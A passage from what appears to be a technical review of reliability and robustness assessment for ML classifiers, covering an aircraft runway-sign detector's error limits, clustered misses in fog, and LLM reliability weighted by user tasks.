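The confidence limits also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they cannot be, because every recorded point affects the density in many cells. If the errors in all the cells were perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation could be up to √62,500 = 250 times the calculated one. Dong and colleagues make this assumption mainly to keep the mathematics manageable and admit that it is hard to justify.

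For images, they further assume that the choice of regions is the main source of uncertainty, and ignore errors in the density and in the error rates. Testing more regions reduces this uncertainty but takes more computing time. At 6.74 seconds per region, the 25,000 regions for one CIFAR-10 network take about 47 hours if run one after another.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* gives a more cautious option for cells that nobody can test. If the tested cells cover 99% of operation, the assessor can set the error rate in the rest to 1, which adds 0.01 to the estimate of R. Applying the same rule to empty cells would ensure that errors there are not left out of the estimate, but it would raise the estimate considerably where labelled data are sparse. If a tenth of all inputs fell in empty cells, the estimate could never be below 0.10.

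An ordinary test set can be used without cells, a density or assumptions about how inputs vary nearby. Dong and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with new cases around each original image. These cases do not replace new images, because a thousand noisy versions of one photograph contain almost no information about how the detector handles a different sign.

### Later models, including language models

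Later researchers have mostly developed either the local error rates or the weighted sum. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) focuses on the local rates. Its algorithm, RoMA, applies random disturbances to a fixed input, normalises the model's confidence scores, and uses a normal distribution to calculate how often a disturbance would cause a confident wrong answer. This needs no knowledge of the model's internals, but for very rare failures the result depends on the normal curve being accurate far from its centre. RoMA does not cover attackers, by design.

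*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to such methods, recommends that the distribution of disturbances reflect the operational profile. Uniform noise would then need to be justified by the intended use. According to the guide, a greater challenge is carrying the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final reliability figure.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but replaces the cells with types of task. Programming might be one domain, with Python and C++ as subdomains, each weighted by its share of a user's work. The method uses results from one subdomain in the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps where there are few tests. The paper defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future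 tasks without failure, and assumes that each task starts in a fresh session.

Their model also allows for uncertainty in an assessor's prior belief. Suppose the model under test fails 3 of 10 tasks, and the prior is equivalent to one to three earlier failures and one to three earlier successes. The estimated failure rate then lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. The assessor can report this whole range instead of having to defend a single prior.

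*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* illustrates the effect of the weights with GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see a success rate of about 87%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be about 59%.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends this approach to several language models working together. It estimates each model's failure probability on each type of task, then combines these probabilities according to how the workflow uses the models' answers. It represents each task type's share of usage as an interval that narrows as the usage log grows.

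The model of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues has no separate term for local robustness. Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words and get answers of different quality, and one test prompt per task would not show this. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an experiment in which changes of prompt format that preserved the meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. It proposes two distributions, one for how often each task occurs and another for how users phrase it. Write P(d) for the probability of task d, K(x | d) for the probability that a user phrases it as prompt x, and e(x) for the probability that the model fails on x:

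R = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · e(x)

The inner sum corresponds to eᵢ in the cell model, except that it covers phrasings instead of nearby pixels and weights them by their real frequencies instead of uniformly. Two prompts belong to the same task only if the same answers are acceptable for both, and closeness in a compressed space does not guarantee this. For example, "Take the tablet with food" and "Take the tablet without food" differ by a few letters and might lie close together, but they mean opposite things.

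The proposal also includes a warning against counting the same variation twice. If the test prompts are a random sample of what users type, they already include different phrasings at their natural rates, so adding a separate penalty for poor robustness would overstate R. The same applies to the sign detector's 20,000 images, which already contain the camera's ordinary noise.

This is still a research agenda without a validated method. Its proposed test, which would also suit the cell model, is to compare competing estimates by how well they predict failures in later operation. For the Siemens data, enough new labelled points would show whether 0.0049 or 0.0180 was closer to the truth.

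## Applying the split to an aircraft emergency braking system

An assessor can judge an error of 0.106 only against a limit. Pai derives a limit for the sign detector from the safety objective of the braking system that contains it. The assessor can then ask how much of that limit each part of the error takes up, and whether limiting the sum of the parts protects the aircraft.

### From the safety objective to a limit per image

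A forward-facing camera sends images to the detector, which reports a hit or a miss for each one. Other software checks twelve successive reports and confirms a sign if enough of them are hits, and a controller then warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning. Since the crew should see the sign anyway, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

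A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the detector fails to confirm. The calculations below treat a taxi operation as one approach to one sign. Aircraft encounter two signs per flight on average, so the allocation per taxi operation is half that, or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The number of images depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. It taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and brakes at 6 m/s², the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about another 20 while braking. That leaves roughly 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so the twelve images arrive about a tenth of a second apart.

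Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in a single image. Six hits are enough to confirm a sign, so the system fails if there are seven or more misses. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of failing to confirm the sign is:

F(p) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose the k missed images. For p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. F(p) reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires the generalisation error R to be at most 0.124.

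A detector can miss one sign in eight and still meet an objective of one in 5,000, because seven misses among twelve images are very unlikely if the misses are independent. The whole derivation relies on this independence.

The limit also depends on how many hits the system requires. Solving F(p) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ for other thresholds gives a limit of 0.083 if the system requires seven hits and 0.173 if it requires five. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 0.087 and 0.177, from a graph.) If a single hit were enough, the detector could miss 49% of images. A lower threshold always looks better here because the calculation leaves out false alarms, which would become more common.

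### The test target and the number of images

Pai does not let developers use the whole limit. The error measured in testing must be at most 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.024 below the limit. Half of this gap, 0.012, is the tolerance for sampling error, and the other half is a safety margin. With a probability of 0.001 that the estimate is off by more than the tolerance, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

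n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,392.02

The developers therefore need 26,393 independent images for a tolerance of 0.012. Using the full gap of 0.024 as the tolerance would reduce this to 6,599 but leave no safety margin. Pai notes that a normal approximation could give a smaller number. For an error rate of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.012, it gives about 6,800.

### Corrections to the earlier safety assessment

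The braking system comes from Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai keeps their safety objective but corrects the fault tree. According to Pai, they treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, although a warning can also fail to appear when all the equipment is working. Pai classes this second case as a malfunction, and the fault tree includes an inadequate neural network as a cause of it.

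Pai also objects to their use of a Poisson distribution, for which they gave little justification. They required five hits and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image. Under the binomial formula, the probability of missing a sign with these values is about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective.

### Spending the limit

The sign detector's error of 0.106 is below the limit of 0.124 but above the test target of 0.1, so strictly it fails the test requirement. An assessor might still accept that its R is below the limit, because Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 20,000 test images, puts R at no more than 0.120. However, the test set is about 6,400 images smaller than the one Pai asks for.

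The remainder R(g) uses 0.076 of the limit and the robustness part R(r) uses 0.030, which leaves 0.018. If the error rates on normal and abnormal images stay at 0.08 and 0.60, the abnormal share π at which the detector reaches the limit is given by:

0.08 + 0.52 · π = 0.124

π = 0.044 / 0.52 ≈ 0.085

The detector therefore exceeds the limit once more than about 8.5% of images are abnormal. It would do so at the foggier airport and in the winter months from the earlier examples, where the abnormal share is 10% and R is 0.132 at these error rates. The split is useful here because the assessor needs only the abnormal share to tell where the detector would no longer be acceptable.

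The limit is much less useful for controlling the error rate on abnormal images, e_A. With π at 0.05 and R(g) at 0.076:

0.076 + 0.05 · e_A ≤ 0.124

e_A ≤ 0.96

A detector could miss 96% of the signs in fog and glare and still satisfy the limit on R. Even the stricter test target of 0.1 would allow it to miss 48%.

### Fog that lasts for a whole approach

Pai does not calculate how clustered misses would affect whether the detector meets the objective, but the binomial formula and the invented test results are enough for an estimate. If all twelve images are independent, the detector's chance of missing a sign is F(0.106) ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, well within the objective.

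Fog does not come and go within 1.2 seconds, however. Suppose that fog affects all twelve images in 5% of approaches and none in the other 95%. (For simplicity, "fog" here covers all the abnormal conditions.) Suppose also that misses are independent once the weather is given. The chance of missing a sign is then:

0.05 × F(0.60) + 0.95 × F(0.08)

= 0.05 × 0.665 + 0.95 × 0.0000116

≈ 0.033

This is about 166 times the objective, although R is still 0.106. In fog the detector misses 7.2 of the twelve images on average, so the system usually fails to confirm the sign. Almost all the risk comes from approaches in fog, and clear weather contributes only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

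The result could be worse if misses also cluster for other reasons, such as a dirty or damaged sign. The following table compares four patterns of misses with the same R of 0.106.

| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing a sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in all images | 0.000073 | 0.37 |
| Independent once the weather is given | 0.033 | 166 |
| All twelve images missed, or none | 0.106 | 530 |
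| Exactly seven images missed, or none | 0.182 | 909 |

The last row is the worst possible case. Twelve images contain 12 · R misses on average, and the system needs at least seven to miss a sign, so without any assumption about independence:

chance of missing a sign ≤ 12 · R / 7

R alone would guarantee the objective only if it were at most 7/12 of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.00012. That is roughly a thousandth of the limit of 0.124, and a camera-based detector probably can't achieve it. The assessor therefore needs to know how misses are distributed over approaches, which can't be worked out from R or its two parts.

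### Separate limits for each condition

If the detector keeps its error rate of 0.08 in clear weather, it can meet the objective only if:

F(e_A) ≤ (0.0002 − 0.000011) / 0.05 ≈ 0.0038

This requires a miss rate in fog of at most about 0.20, instead of 0.60. The limit would still be about 0.20 even if the detector never missed a sign in clear weather.

The developers can divide the allowance between fog and clear weather in other ways. Each row of the next table exactly meets the objective, up to rounding, if misses are independent given the weather.

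| How the objective is divided | Limit in fog | Limit in clear weather | R(r) | R(g) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same miss rate in both | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.006 | 0.118 | 0.124 |
| Half the allowed failures to each | 0.179 | 0.112 | 0.009 | 0.106 | 0.115 |
| Present clear-weather rate, the rest to fog | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.086 |

A single limit on R could not replace these pairs. A detector with an R of 0.124 meets the objective if its misses are spread evenly over both conditions, but the present detector fails with an R of 0.106. A limit on R(r) is more informative. The present detector's R(r) of 0.030 is three times the largest value in the table, so a limit of 0.010 would have excluded it.

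A limit on R(r) still depends on the abnormal share. If only 1% of approaches were foggy, a detector that missed every sign in fog would have an R(r) of 0.010 and would miss a sign in 1% of approaches, 50 times the objective. Limiting the error rates themselves is therefore better. The limits in the first row of the table also work at any airport, because a detector that meets the objective in fog and in clear weather separately also meets it for any mixture of the two. The assessor therefore does not have to know how often fog occurs.

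Separate limits protect only against the differences that the chosen conditions capture. Suppose the detector misses 5% of images in light fog and 35% in dense fog, an average of 20% if each makes up half of the foggy approaches. The chance of missing a sign in dense fog is F(0.35) ≈ 0.085, and the overall chance is about 0.0021, more than ten times the objective. The average over all fog hides the problem, just as R did. The assessor could set separate limits for light and dense fog, but dense fog also varies, and each further division leaves fewer test images per condition.

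Developers who cannot meet a limit in fog could exclude fog from the operational design domain and switch the detector off when visibility is poor. That would satisfy the requirements but remove the warning when the crew probably needs it most. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name perception in degraded visual conditions as one of the problems that aviation is adopting machine learning to solve.

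### Verification on dependent images

Pai recognises that successive video images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's independence assumption, but argues that the model serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the system against all ten requirements using dependent data and without the binomial assumptions. One requirement is the original objective, that the probability of missing a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The detector in the example would fail this requirement, so anyone who followed the whole method would discover the fault.

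They would also discover it quickly. With a 3.3% chance of missing a sign on each approach, the system would have a 97% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent approaches. If the developers collected Pai's 26,393 images as runs of twelve, they would have about 2,200 approaches, and the system would miss the sign in about 73 of them. The same number of images picked at random from different approaches would give a good estimate of R but would not reveal the fault. Finding it depends on keeping the images of each approach together in the test data and scoring the approaches as well as the images.

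Another requirement could also help. Pai sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for each run of twelve images, which is the average number of misses at an error rate of 0.1 plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. Three misses in a run are enough to exceed it. This limit would work well as a diagnostic, since over 99% of the foggy approaches in the example would exceed it, and a developer who looked at them would soon notice the fog. It cannot be a strict rule for every approach, because a detector that just meets the target of 0.1 would break it in 11% of approaches even with independent misses.

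Showing that a good detector meets the objective is much harder than exposing a bad one. For 99.9% confidence, the system would have to confirm the sign in about 34,500 independent approaches without failure. That is over 400,000 images, and foggy approaches would have to make up the right share of them. This is presumably one reason engineers want a requirement per image, which they can test with far less data.

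Pai's argument that the requirements are valid is less convincing. Pai reasons that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", and that they describe the worst tolerable case. But the construction assumes independence, and consistent failure is worse than random behaviour. A detector that consistently fails in fog can satisfy the per-image limit and still miss the objective by a factor of 166. The requirements meet the objective only because the objective is itself one of the ten requirements, so the limit of 0.124 is a useful design target but not evidence that the system meets its objective.

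The same is true of Pai's argument that the miss probability is constant. The probability may be constant on average over all approaches, as long as the operating distribution does not drift. But in a foggy approach it is 0.60 instead of 0.106, and the system decides within a single approach.

### Requirements for two runway alignment systems

Two later works on systems that align an aircraft with a runway also deal with errors that an average can hide. Both concern regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class.

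Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written in Turin with Leonardo's helicopter division, warns that a regression model may have a very good mean absolute error but critical errors locally. As an invented illustration, a model that is 1 metre off in 95% of cases and 10 metres off in the other 5% has a mean error of only 1.45 metres. Dalla Corte therefore proposes the Exceedance Rate, which is the share of the n predictions whose error Eᵢ is larger than a safety threshold τ:

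ExR(τ) = (1/n) · Σ 1[|Eᵢ| > τ]

With a threshold of 5 metres, the model in the illustration has an Exceedance Rate of 5%. This rate is the empirical risk under a zero-one loss that counts an error above the threshold as 1 and any other error as 0, so the identity between generalisation error and failure probability extends to regression. According to Dalla Corte, the rate estimates a failure probability if the data are representative, the reference values are accurate, the relation between inputs and outputs is stable, and the function actually fails when the error exceeds the threshold. An assessor could then split the rate into R(r) and R(g) as for the sign detector.

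Dalla Corte acknowledges that the Exceedance Rate is still an average, but it can be calculated for subgroups of the data to find critical regions. Dalla Corte's thesis sets out three quantitative requirements, for a global metric, a local metric and operational tolerance. Having a local requirement alongside a global one resembles the separate limits that the sign detector needs. Dalla Corte also adds a generalisation bound to the metrics as a margin, much as Pai keeps the test target below the limit.

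Subgroups do not account for clustering in time, because an Exceedance Rate of 5% could mean one bad prediction in every twenty or a full minute of bad predictions in every twenty minutes. Dalla Corte discusses one extreme form of clustering, a frozen output, where the model keeps returning the same value. The thesis suggests analysing frozen outputs separately because they have different triggers and need different means of detection. Converting an Exceedance Rate into a failure probability per flight hour is left to future work.

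The other system comes from *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published this report in July 2026, but it does not represent FAA policy. The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a failure could be catastrophic.

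The report includes test results for a network trained on simulated images from four lighting conditions. The loss combines the squared errors in position and heading.

| Lighting | Test images | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 6,588 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 6,595 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 6,561 | 2.7 |
| Night | 6,652 | 15.7 |

The average squared error over all 26,396 images is about 6.4, which does not represent any of the four conditions well. Night images make up a quarter of the test set but account for 62% of the total loss. These squared errors are not failure probabilities, and the test set contains each condition equally often by design, but the breakdown shows how much an assessor would miss by looking only at the average.

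Paul and colleagues list a robustness failure of the network as a failure condition, separate from inputs outside the training distribution. They describe it as a wrong output caused by common environmental noise that the training data did not include. To address it, they propose a requirement that the training data contain artificial variations covering "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The requirement sets no limit on the remaining error, and they describe it as notional and do not assess its quality.

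Their own results suggest that such a requirement is not enough. The training data included about 45,000 night images, a quarter of the total, and the network was still four to six times worse at night than in the other conditions. A numerical limit on the error at night would reveal this.

Paul and colleagues leave open how to quantify a network's failure probability the way engineers do for conventional sensors, and how to test whether a dataset is representative. Another FAA report from a month earlier, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also calls for better methods of managing uncertainty in learnt models. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

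For errors that slip through, Paul and colleagues rely on redundancy. Their system has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This can catch a fault in one camera, but if all three networks made the same mistake at night, their outputs would agree and the check would miss it.

Redundancy would not bring the sign detector within the objective either. Suppose the aircraft had three cameras, each with its own detector, and warned the crew if any one of them confirmed a sign. If all misses were independent, the chance of missing a sign would be F(0.106)³, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³. But fog affects all three cameras. Even if their misses were independent in any given weather, the chance would be 0.05 × 0.665³ ≈ 0.015, which is about 74 times the objective.
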